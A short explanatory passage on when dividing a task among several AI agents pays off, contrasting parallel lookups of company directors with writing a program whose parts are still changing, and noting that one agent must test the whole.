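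Dividing a job among several models is worthwhile when its parts are largely independent, the whole is too much for one agent, and the work is valuable enough to justify the extra tokens. Looking up the directors of dozens of companies meets all three conditions. Writing a program whose parts are still changing usually doesn't, because the parts aren't independent enough. One agent can decide on the interfaces before others start, but an agent still has to be responsible for testing the finished program as a whole.
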